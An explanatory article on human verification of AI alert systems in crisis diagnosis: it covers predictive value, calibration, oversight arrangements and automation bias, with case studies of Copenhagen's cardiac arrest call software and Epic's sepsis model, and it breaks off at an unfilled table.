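# Human checks on AI in crisis diagnosis: why uncertain outputs are verified before people act on them

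## Probabilistic outputs and the role of the human checker

Crisis diagnosis means working out from incomplete data whether an emergency is under way or near, and what kind it is. Dispatchers do this when a caller describes a relative who has collapsed, as do epidemiologists reading reports of unusual pneumonia from one district and military officers watching an early-warning screen. Hospitals, emergency services, health agencies, banks and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for part of this work. The systems sift more data than any staff could read and raise an alert when a case resembles past emergencies. The alerts are estimates. Some are false, and the systems miss some emergencies, so organisations usually have a person check the output before anyone takes a serious step based on it. European law requires such oversight for high-risk systems.

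People use the phrase "crisis diagnosis" loosely. In medicine, a crisis is the critical phase of an illness, when the patient will either recover or die. Emergency managers use the word more widely. In *The Crisis Approach*, Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers (2017) use a definition in which a serious threat to a system's basic structures or values forces vital decisions under time pressure and great uncertainty. They call the recognition step "early detection" and "sense making". In business writing, Kash and Darling's *Crisis management* (1998) places diagnosis between prevention and intervention. In *When an Incident Becomes a Crisis*, a DRJ trade article, the Microsoft crisis manager Nikita Saran says a technical fault becomes a crisis when it starts to require executive trade-offs and disclosure to regulators.

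An alert system's accuracy can be measured only if someone can establish afterwards which cases were real. Someone can establish within minutes whether a patient's heart has stopped, but whether a company or a country is in crisis depends partly on people agreeing that it is, and Boin and colleagues stress that people often disagree.

All the senses involve poor evidence at the moment of decision. The signals are vague and contradictory, and fragments that later look like obvious warnings are hard to tell from noise at the time. People misread them even without AI. Boin and colleagues describe the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where control-room operators misunderstood a warning and applied a procedure that was correct for a different problem. When it made things worse, they were puzzled and applied it again.

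### From data to a score

Most current alert systems use machine learning, which Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain for non-technical readers in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*. An engineer picks a type of mathematical function with many adjustable parameters and collects examples with known outcomes, such as emergency calls paired with a record of what was wrong with the patient. A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. In nearly all deployed systems, the parameters then stay fixed. Given a new case *x*, the function estimates p(*y* | *x*), the probability of outcome *y* given the data. The system raises an alarm if this estimate exceeds a set value, called the alert threshold.

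The score measures how closely a case resembles past cases. The estimate can be very good where examples were plentiful and poor where they were sparse. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate this with a curve fitted through eleven points, which follows the true line where the points are close together but departs from it in the gap between two distant ones. The function still returns a value in the gap, with no sign that it is a guess.

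A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works on the same principle, but it estimates the next fragment of text, so its answer is a chain of probable words. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked an altered riddle, in which a surgeon who is the boy's father says he cannot operate on his son, and the model has to say who the surgeon is. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. The original riddle, which plays on the assumption that surgeons are men, appears widely on the web, and "mother" is by far the most likely answer to anything that resembles it. The model's answer was fluent and firm, and it came with no score showing how likely it was to be true. In the same way, "The caller is describing a stroke" reads the same whether its chance of being true is 95% or 55%.

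### Why most alerts can be false

Four quantities determine how much anyone should trust an alert. The base rate is how common the emergency is among the cases the system looks at. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be real emergencies, which is the number the person receiving the alert needs.

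The last follows from the other three. Real emergencies that raise an alert make up a share of all cases equal to sensitivity × base rate. False alarms make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). Dividing the real alerts by all alerts gives:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Take an invented system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, watching 10,000 cases of which 1% are real emergencies.

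| | Real emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alerts, 90 are real, which gives a predictive value (the share of alerts that are real) of about 15%. A developer could truthfully advertise that the system is right in roughly 95% of all cases, but a system that never raised an alert would be right in 99% of them. Raising sensitivity to 100% increases the predictive value only to 17%, because the false alarms come from the huge group of people with nothing wrong. Raising specificity to 99% increases it to 48%, and using the original system only where one case in ten is real increases it to 67%. Deployed alert systems for cardiac arrest calls and for sepsis also have low predictive values.

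Scoring the same patient repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is right 95% of the time on each image but needs thirty images to judge one item. Its chance of making at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. A system with 95% specificity that scored a healthy patient thirty times would have the same chance of raising at least one false alarm, if its errors were independent. Successive readings of one patient resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

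### Calibration

A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about a fifth of the cases scored 20% are real emergencies. Formally, P(emergency | score = *p*) = *p* for every value of *p*. Analysts usually test this by grouping cases into bands by score, measuring the gap between the average score and the actual frequency in each band, and averaging the gaps with more weight on bands that contain more cases. Calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. If 1% of cases were real emergencies, a system that scored every case 1% would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell any two cases apart.

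A system's calibration also depends on the population it is used on. Suppose the invented system attaches a score of 15% to each case it flags, which is correct where its developers built it. A hospital elsewhere buys it, and there the emergency is ten times rarer, at one case in a thousand. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, fewer than 2% of the alerts are now real, but the screen still shows 15%. Someone who knows the new base rate can correct the score, because an alert from this system multiplies the odds by 18 (sensitivity divided by one minus specificity), so odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999. In a new outbreak or a new kind of attack, nobody knows the base rate. The link between signs and emergency may also have changed, through new equipment or a new variant of a disease, and then the factor of 18 is wrong too. Stadelmann and colleagues list such shifts among the reasons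 why accuracy in testing is a poor guide to reliability in use.

Language models add another problem, because someone first has to extract a confidence score from them. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) used the two usual methods on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. One records the probability the model assigns internally to its chosen option, and the other prompts the model to state its confidence. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence. GPT-5 did better in the other half of the study, where the researchers added warnings that clinical details might be missing. It was right 82% to 84% of the time whatever the warning, and its stated confidence was slightly below that.

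Other tests have found both overconfidence and underconfidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its stated chance of success averaged 62%, but it succeeded on only 10%. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence above 90%. In one set of 123 such answers, its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 83% of the answers were right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, consistently understated its accuracy, and two models scored better on calibration than the human tester.

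An average can also hide poor results in the cases that matter. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was underconfident overall, with perfect accuracy in most conditions but confidence of only 75% to 85%. In one condition, where signs of Alzheimer-type disease competed with signs of depression, it got four of nine cases right at an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials prove little, but doctors would want the confidence figure to be reliable in ambiguous cases like these. None of the tests discussed here involved a live emergency.

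### When to act

Given a probability, the decision to act depends on what the two possible errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, C_false the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_miss the cost of failing to act on a real emergency. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when the second product is larger, which rearranges to:

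Act when *p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, it is worth acting on any alert with a probability above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The invented system's alerts, at about 15%, are well above that threshold, and acting on them is justified whenever a miss is more than 5.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. Five out of six alerts are false, but that is no argument against the system when a false alarm does little harm, as when the response is to send a nurse to look. If the response is to evacuate a town or fire on an aircraft, a false alarm may be as harmful as a miss, which raises the threshold to 50%.

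Writers on crises mostly lean towards acting. Boin and colleagues want organisations to respond to faint signals and tolerate false alarms, and Saran calls under-escalation "consistently the costlier failure mode". Under the rule, such advice assumes that *p* is calibrated and that someone has estimated the harm from both kinds of error. It also assumes that the harm from each false alarm is fixed, although a false alarm may make people slower to respond to later warnings.

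A human check can make an alert reliable enough to act on. Suppose a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so acting is justified only when the chance of a real emergency is above 20%. An alert with a 15% chance of being real falls short. Now suppose a checker examines each alert using fresh evidence, confirming 90% of the real emergencies and rejecting 90% of the false alarms. About 81 real emergencies and 50 false alarms remain, so a confirmed alert has a 62% chance of being real. However, the check takes time, and the checker wrongly dismisses nine real emergencies. The check also cannot catch the ten emergencies that never raised an alert, because the checker examines only alerts.

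The larger drawback of a human check can be the time it takes. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, where an ordinary alarm with no AI detected the fire. French fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, so the message went to an employee on his third day in the job, who had to send a guard up to look. The guard went to the wrong attic, in the neighbouring sacristy. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the brigade.

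Verification means testing an output against evidence that does not come from the system that produced it. A checker who sees only the score, or the same data through the same display, adds no such evidence, so the alert's probability stays at 15%. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of an intensive-care doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that it has shaped the doctor's own sense of which patients are in danger. Such a doctor can overrule the system's alerts without being an independent check on them.

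### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The common terms for human oversight describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system's output has no effect until a person approves it or acts on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts with nobody placed to intervene. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) takes a broader term, human in command, from European Union guidelines of 2019. It means that people hold ultimate authority over the system, however much it does alone, and it can be combined with any of the other arrangements.

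Baum and Laux distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the process halts, the person is in the loop, and if it continues, the person is on the loop. A system that waits for approval therefore has a person in the loop, while one that proceeds unless vetoed within thirty seconds has a person on the loop, though the two look similar on a screen. A compulsory signature that everyone gives without reading still counts as in the loop, so Baum and Laux deny that being in the loop amounts to oversight. The answer also depends on which decision one asks about. An alert system may raise alarms without anyone's permission, while the ambulance leaves only when a dispatcher sends it. A person can also exercise control beforehand by setting the alert threshold, and may well affect more cases that way than anyone who reviews alerts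 one at a time.

The term "human-in-the-loop" is not used uniformly. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves it for systems that make most decisions themselves and refer exceptions to a person, and uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems where people decide with a machine's advice. *Crisis Analytics* (2016) describes an early example of the first kind, a tool called AIDR that tagged messages sent during disasters and attached a confidence level to each tag, so that a person could step in when confidence was low. This design limits the human workload, but it depends entirely on calibration, because mistakes made with high confidence never reach the person.

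Chiodo and colleagues draw a finer distinction with a notion from computability theory, the oracle machine. This is a program that at certain points puts a question to an outside source and continues with whatever answer comes back. Here the outside source is a person. They count a query as real only if the answer can change the result, and they leave out the power to halt everything, since that changes no result and merely prevents one. This yields three set-ups:

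- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The person can let the process run or stop it.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- In *involved interaction* there are several, with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer affects what the program does next.

Chiodo and colleagues use the example of a route planner. It may offer one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from, or it may ask when the driver has to arrive and who else is coming, then suggest the train. For an emergency call, the equivalents would be an alert that the dispatcher can only cancel, a ranked list of conditions to pick from, and a system that prompts the dispatcher to ask whether the patient's chest is moving and revises its estimate based on the reply. Chiodo and colleagues prefer the last kind, since a person who contributes along the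 way can catch errors before they reach the output. But it takes time, and it makes blame harder to assign afterwards because nobody can easily separate the person's contribution from the program's. A check at the end of the process can become monitoring in practice if the checker considers only the score.

### Reasons for keeping a person in control

Four reasons recur in the literature, and each is a claim about how people and systems behave which experience could show to be wrong.

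People have context that the data lack. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a military system that ranks a site as hostile because it matches patterns from earlier conflicts, while an operator familiar with the area knows that civilians have since started moving supplies through it. The argument is sound if the checker has that local knowledge and enough time to use it.

Somebody must answer for the decision, and officials on a crisis-management panel in the United Arab Emirates, quoted in Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026), put most weight on this. Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador there and a former deputy defence minister, said that responsibility for a wrong recommendation lies with "the person who presses the button". Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the UAE's National Operations Center, said that teams facing missiles and drones often had 90 seconds to act. Making someone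 responsible for a decision does not improve it, though, and the wrong person may be held responsible. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the human operator bore all the criminal liability, as Chiodo and colleagues recount, even though the car's first collision warning reached the operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) begins its case for oversight with the risk that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, could take wrong actions that no one can undo. Under the cost rule, this risk is a reason to require more certainty before acting. It also supports adding a human checker, but only if the checker would catch the error.

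A crisis may be unlike anything in the AI's training data. Saran observes that AI is least reliable in novel events, which is also when people are most likely to consult it. But people reason from precedent too. Boin and colleagues describe how trained operators in a crisis compare what they see with situations they remember, then choose the response that went with the closest match. Ben Kite, a retired British major general on the same panel as Balanutsa, thought most failures in crises came from how people interpret information and seldom from a lack of it.

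### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias and anchoring can make a human check worthless even when the checker has the necessary evidence and authority. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite other available evidence. In the invented example, it would affect both rows of the table. The checker would accept false alarms among the 585 alerts, and a nurse who would once have worried about one of the ten unflagged patients would be reassured by the lack of an alert. Anchoring can add to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who see a system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it.

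Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after many false ones. When 495 of 585 alerts are false, any ten in a row have a nearly one in five chance of including no real emergency, so a conscientious checker will regularly face long runs of false alarms. Chiodo and colleagues suspect something similar happened at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, when two men allegedly carried firearms past AI scanners and the staff who did the second screening. Those staff may have been tired, and may have lost faith in a scanner that mostly flagged people with no weapon.

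If the checker approves every alert, the predictive value stays at 15%, and if the checker dismisses every alert, overall sensitivity falls to zero. A high volume of cases pushes people towards one or the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest but slowest arrangement, and expects it to decay into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. It recommends keeping case-by-case approval for high stakes and vulnerable people, and supervising the rest more loosely. In crisis diagnosis the stakes are high nearly everywhere, which is also why organisations set their thresholds low. A threshold of 1% may be right by the cost rule and still overload the checker.

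## Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen emergency calls

In 2018 and 2019, Copenhagen's ambulance service ran a randomised trial of software that raised an alert when an emergency call resembled past calls about cardiac arrest. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, but showing them its alerts made no clear difference to how many they recognised.

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood. The chance of survival falls by about 10% for each minute between collapse and the start of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), according to Emergency Medical Services Copenhagen's trial registration entry, *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*. The caller often has to start chest compressions, following a dispatcher's instructions over the phone. Before giving those instructions, the dispatcher has to recognise the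 cardiac arrest from what a frightened caller says.

Dispatchers often fail to recognise cardiac arrest. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, cite a systematic review in which dispatchers recognised 79% of arrests, with results ranging from 46% to 98%. The most common obstacle is agonal breathing, the gasping that occurs in 30% to 60% of arrests. Callers describe it as snoring or weak breathing, and both they and dispatchers often mistake it for normal breathing.

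### How the alert worked

The project grew out of a 2016 meeting between the ambulance service and Corti, a new Danish company whose software found patterns in phone conversations. The service's researchers had just reviewed 1,300 recorded arrest calls to see what the unrecognised ones had in common. Den Præhospitale Virksomhed's *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkendelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a set of slides from the ambulance service, estimates that around 250 of the region's roughly 1,300 arrests a year were still unrecognised when the ambulance arrived. Callers recognised roughly 30% themselves, and staff recognised 73% of the rest.

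The software analyzed live calls to 112, the emergency number. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes how one neural network turned the speech into text and a classifier then used the text to estimate the probability that the call concerned a cardiac arrest. The classifier updated its estimate every second, based on everything said so far. When the probability passed a preset threshold, the words "Suspect cardiac arrest" could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore the alert, but one who accepted it had instructions to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. The system was human-in-the-loop because the alert did not send help by itself.

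The alert came with no explanation, so dispatchers couldn't tell which words had set it off. Researchers elsewhere couldn't find out much either, because the model's details are proprietary (*Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, 2023).

In a sample call from the 2017 slides, the dispatcher asks whether a man is breathing, and his relative is unsure. At 1 minute 13 seconds, the relative says that he is gasping and that it sounds like snoring. An alert two seconds later gives a probability of "over 90%" and suggests chest compressions. In live use, fewer than one in five alerts were correct.

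A dispatcher can check an alert by asking the caller to look at the patient again and say whether the chest is rising. The answer adds evidence that was not in the conversation the software had analyzed, provided the caller can see the patient and judge correctly.

### The recordings from 2014

Before the trial, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested the software on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, 918 of them for cardiac arrests. The software recognised 84.1% of the arrests and the dispatchers recognised 72.5%. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, ten seconds faster than the dispatchers'. It also raised more false alarms. Of the calls it flagged, 20.9% were real arrests, compared with 33.0% of those in which dispatchers suspected one. However, its yes-or-no result was based on the whole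 recording, and a useful alert has to come during the call.

Dispatchers and the software often missed the same arrests, which limits how well they can cover for each other. Both recognised 655 of the arrests, the software alone recognised 117, and the dispatchers alone recognised 10. Both missed the other 136, compared with about 40 expected if their misses had been unrelated. The likely reason is that both depended on the same caller. In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) looked at arrests that the software missed in live use and found problems that could also mislead a person: in 31% the caller had described a completely different condition, in 28% the caller had reported normal breathing, and in 23% there was a language barrier.

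Dispatchers missed 117 arrests that the software recognised, and these misses look more preventable. Dispatchers had asked about consciousness in 87% of those calls, compared with 96% of the calls where they recognised the arrest. The caller was also less likely to be at the patient's side. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the software should not send ambulances on its own. They proposed using it to prompt dispatchers to concentrate on breathing and consciousness.

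### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The service received 226,130 calls, of which the software processed 169,049. It flagged 5,847 of them, and 5,242 were eligible for the trial. A random-number program assigned each eligible call either to a group where the alert appeared on the screen or to one where the system hid the alert but recorded when it would have appeared. The same staff, nurses and paramedics with six weeks of dispatch training, handled calls in both groups.

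The researchers then checked the calls against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry and removed those without a confirmed arrest. They also removed repeat calls, calls in which someone had already started CPR, and a few other categories of call. That left 654 arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
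| Mean time to the software's alert | 1.39 min | 1.33 min |
| Mean time to the dispatcher's recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher gave CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The 2.6 percentage point difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = .15). Dispatchers were no faster with alerts, and the differences in CPR instructions were not statistically significant either.

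Dispatchers recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after a visible alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. Those who saw the alert apparently went on questioning the caller and reached their conclusion at about the usual pace.

The trial was poorly suited to detecting a small benefit from alerts. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points in recognition, roughly the gap between the software and the dispatchers in the 2014 recordings. But the trial included only calls that the software flagged, and dispatchers recognise most of those arrests anyway. In the trial they recognised 90.5% without alerts, so perfect performance would have added only 9.5 points. They had also recognised most flagged arrests in the 2014 recordings, 655 of 772 (85%). A standard 95% confidence interval for the trial's difference runs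 from about −1.6 to +6.8 points. A gain near the top of that range would have removed most of the remaining misses among flagged calls.

The researchers acknowledge that dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and then done better on calls where the alert was hidden. That would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

The software was down for a quarter of all calls because the server was too small. The outages were equally common in cardiac arrest calls and other calls, so they probably didn't distort the comparison. They would be more of a problem in everyday use. A dispatcher who saw no alert couldn't tell whether the software had found nothing or wasn't running, and might have been wrongly reassured.

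Removing the false alerts after randomisation also meant that the trial didn't test for automation bias, which would have appeared as extra emergency responses to calls without an arrest when the alert was visible. There were 2,122 false alerts in the group that saw them and 2,161 in the group that didn't, which would have allowed a good test. But the published figures on ambulance responses combine the two groups, so readers can't tell from them whether visible alerts misled dispatchers.

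### Four false alerts in five

Across all the calls it processed, the software had a sensitivity of 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers, whose figure includes calls in which they could see an alert. Specificity was 97.4% for the software and 99.6% for the dispatchers. The positive predictive value was 17.8% for the software's alerts and 55.8% for the dispatchers' own suspicions.

Because arrests are rare, 17.8% of the software's alerts were real. There were 1,110 arrests among the 169,049 calls, or one in 152. The software flagged 85.0% of the arrests, about 944, and 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, about 4,366, for a total of about 5,310 alerts. The same calculation for the dispatchers gives about 860 real arrests and 670 false alarms. Their specificity was only 2.2 points higher than the software's, yet they raised less than a sixth as many false alarms. For half the software's alerts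 to be real at the same sensitivity, its false-alarm rate would have had to be under 0.6%.

Some of the false alerts were understandable. Blomberg and colleagues found that 13% concerned people who already showed irreversible signs of death. In another 28%, the caller had reported that the patient was unconscious, which is a reasonable ground for suspecting cardiac arrest.

### Whether ignoring the alerts was an error

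If dispatchers had seen and acted on every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. The alert was hidden from dispatchers in 32 of those calls, so the direct evidence that they ignored correct alerts comes from the other 22.

Acting on every alert would also have meant responding to 4,283 false alarms. Most of those calls had already received the full response for a suspected arrest, but 1,519 had not. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that sending it to those 1,519 calls would have raised the number of ambulances dispatched with lights and sirens from 56,449 to 57,968, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised, or three a day in a region of 1.8 million people.

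Of all alerts, 17.8% were for real cardiac arrests. Among the alerts that would have changed what the dispatcher did, there were 54 real arrests and 1,519 false alarms, so only about 3.4% were real. The share was lower because dispatchers had talked to the caller and already acted on most of the real arrests. A dispatcher who still saw no arrest and set the alert aside was therefore right about 97% of the time.

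Dispatchers who ignored these alerts would be right about 28 times out of 29, but by the cost rule, heeding the alerts is still worthwhile if a missed arrest does more than 28 times as much harm as an unnecessary ambulance. The average harm of a missed arrest is less than a lost life, because recognising an arrest doesn't save a life each time. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in about 69% of the arrests they recognised, which would be 37 of the 54. If those instructions raised a patient's chance of survival by five percentage points, a figure chosen only for illustration, heeding every alert would have saved about two lives over the 16 months, with some 800 unnecessary ambulances sent for each life saved. The true benefit is unknown because the trial did not compare survival. The harm from extra dispatches is uncertain too. The count of 1,519 covers only ambulances, but the protocol also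 called for a physician-staffed vehicle. An extra dispatch does little harm on a quiet night but could delay help for someone else on a busy one.

An ambulance service could reasonably decide that sending three extra ambulances a day is worthwhile. It would then have to require dispatchers to follow the alerts, because a dispatcher who judges each call on its merits will nearly always have good reason not to.

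The trial's protocol told dispatchers who accepted an alert to send help immediately, whereas the 2019 proposal had been for a flag that prompted them to ask again about breathing and consciousness. Asking again takes a few seconds, and the answer would be independent of the software's estimate, so it might have been worth doing even when the chance of cardiac arrest was 3.4%. It would not have helped when the caller couldn't reach the patient or mistook gasping for breathing.

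Why dispatchers ignored the alerts is unclear. Blomberg and colleagues wished in hindsight that they had trained the dispatchers more, and wrote that the software needed both better specificity and the dispatchers' confidence. Volume seems an unlikely explanation, as the 2,581 visible alerts amounted to about five a day for the whole centre, though dispatchers could still have learned that most were wrong. Dispatchers don't act on every prompt from non-machine sources either. *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports that dispatchers in the same region alerted nearby volunteers in only 57% of the cases that qualified.

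The region adopted the software anyway. *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), Region Hovedstaden's catalogue of its AI projects, reports that the software is in use as permanent decision support, under a heading that translates as "Artificial intelligence saves more lives". In it, Freddy Lippert, who directed the ambulance service and was one of the trial's researchers, says that staff recognise at best 75% of arrests and that the software makes it possible to recognise 10% more. That is the gain the software can achieve by itself, and dispatchers working with it in the trial got at most a small part of it.

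### Emergency call centres since the trial

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18. Only two were randomised trials, the Copenhagen one and a Swedish trial from 2026. Eleven others developed a model and tested it only on data from the same source, without checking its calibration, even though European law now treats the triage of emergency calls as a high-risk use of AI. Software alone has also recognised cardiac arrests well elsewhere. A Swedish evaluation of real-time detection, which Lee and colleagues summarise, found a sensitivity of 86% and a median recognition time of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers.

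The Swedish trial had a more encouraging result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied moments when more patients needed an ambulance than there were ambulances available. A nurse had already judged each patient to be low priority, and the software scored their risk of deteriorating to help dispatchers decide who should get the first free ambulance. Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the scores and 62.5% without them, a difference that only just reached significance (P = .047). Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias. The advice may have been easier to follow here because the ambulance was going to someone in any case, so accepting the software's ranking required no extra ambulance.

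A second trial of arrest alerts may be coming in Australia. Heart Foundation's *Professor Karen Smith* describes a randomised trial in Victoria of AIDE, a tool that alerts call-takers to a likely arrest, much as the Copenhagen software did. According to Safer Care Victoria's *Artificial intelligence in cardiac arrest*, the state's ambulance service reported encouraging early results with an AI model in August 2021. Lee and colleagues found no published trial results from Victoria in their search.

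Researchers have also begun testing large language models for this work, so far on simulations and recordings. In one simulation, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics on which ambulance request should come first in 76.5% of cases, and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous. ChatCPR, an open-source system from the University of California San Diego, coaches callers through CPR, which is another part of the dispatcher's job. Its developers compared it with dispatchers on recordings of real American emergency calls. TrendWatching, a trend-research firm, reports that ChatCPR beat the dispatchers throughout, with a lead of 15 percentage points for the basic steps of CPR and 36 points for the advanced ones. Coaching only helps once somebody has recognised the arrest, so it would not have helped the patients whose arrests Copenhagen's dispatchers missed.

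Other developers are trying to give the software evidence that dispatchers lack. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, combined transcripts of Norwegian emergency calls with patients' hospital records and prescriptions. Their model recognised 81.0% of strokes with a specificity of 79.6%. It identified 9 of 14 strokes that operators had missed, and correctly ruled out 9 of 41 that they had wrongly suspected. The test data contained 684 strokes among 2,980 calls, and at that rate about 54% of the model's alerts would be correct. But the centre in Bergen handles some 56,000 emergency calls a year, of which perhaps one in a hundred concerns a stroke. With strokes that rare, and the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 4% of alerts would be correct, and dispatchers would have far more false alarms to check than they had in Copenhagen.

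## Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

A Copenhagen dispatcher could test a cardiac arrest alert within seconds by asking whether the patient's chest was moving. Hospital staff have no such quick test for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early signs such as fast breathing and confusion have many other causes, and a laboratory may need a day or more to grow bacteria from a blood sample. Doctors therefore often start antibiotics and fluids on suspicion. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report 1.7 million adult hospital stays for sepsis in the US each year and cite studies in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality.

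An hour matters less to any one patient than that figure may suggest. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 7,401 septic patients at four US health systems, about one in ten of whom died in hospital. If the 4% is a relative increase and delay causes it, treating a patient one hour sooner would cut the risk of death from 10% to about 9.6%, or one life for every 250 patients. That would save nearly 7,000 lives a year across 1.7 million stays, but a single hospital could easily miss the effect in its own figures.

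### How the Epic Sepsis Model works

Epic Systems' sepsis model is built into the electronic records software that the company sells to many US hospitals. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each adult in the emergency department or a hospital bed a score from 0 to 100, based on the vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, medicines and nurses' assessments already in the record. Each hospital sets its own alert threshold. A score above it alerts the clinician to consider treatment, but treatment doesn't start until someone acts, so the system has a human in the loop.

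To check an alert, a nurse or doctor can examine the patient, repeat the measurements or order new tests. One common test measures lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Rereading the chart adds much less information, because the alert is based on the same chart.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and it did badly when outside researchers tested it. Dutta and colleagues summarise an evaluation in which it flagged 33% of septic patients and only 12% of its alerts were right. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments. Fewer than 8% of alerts came within six hours before sepsis began. Among the septic patients who got an alert, half got it after onset.

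Part of the trouble was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who already suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics raised the score by doing so, and might then have taken the alert as independent confirmation. Researchers tested for this by discarding every score produced after treatment had begun. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Dutta and colleagues report that the first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 in this test.

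Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model came out in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first version.

### One score, four thresholds

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 patient visits at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned the model locally before switching it on. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of septic patients at each one.

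| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
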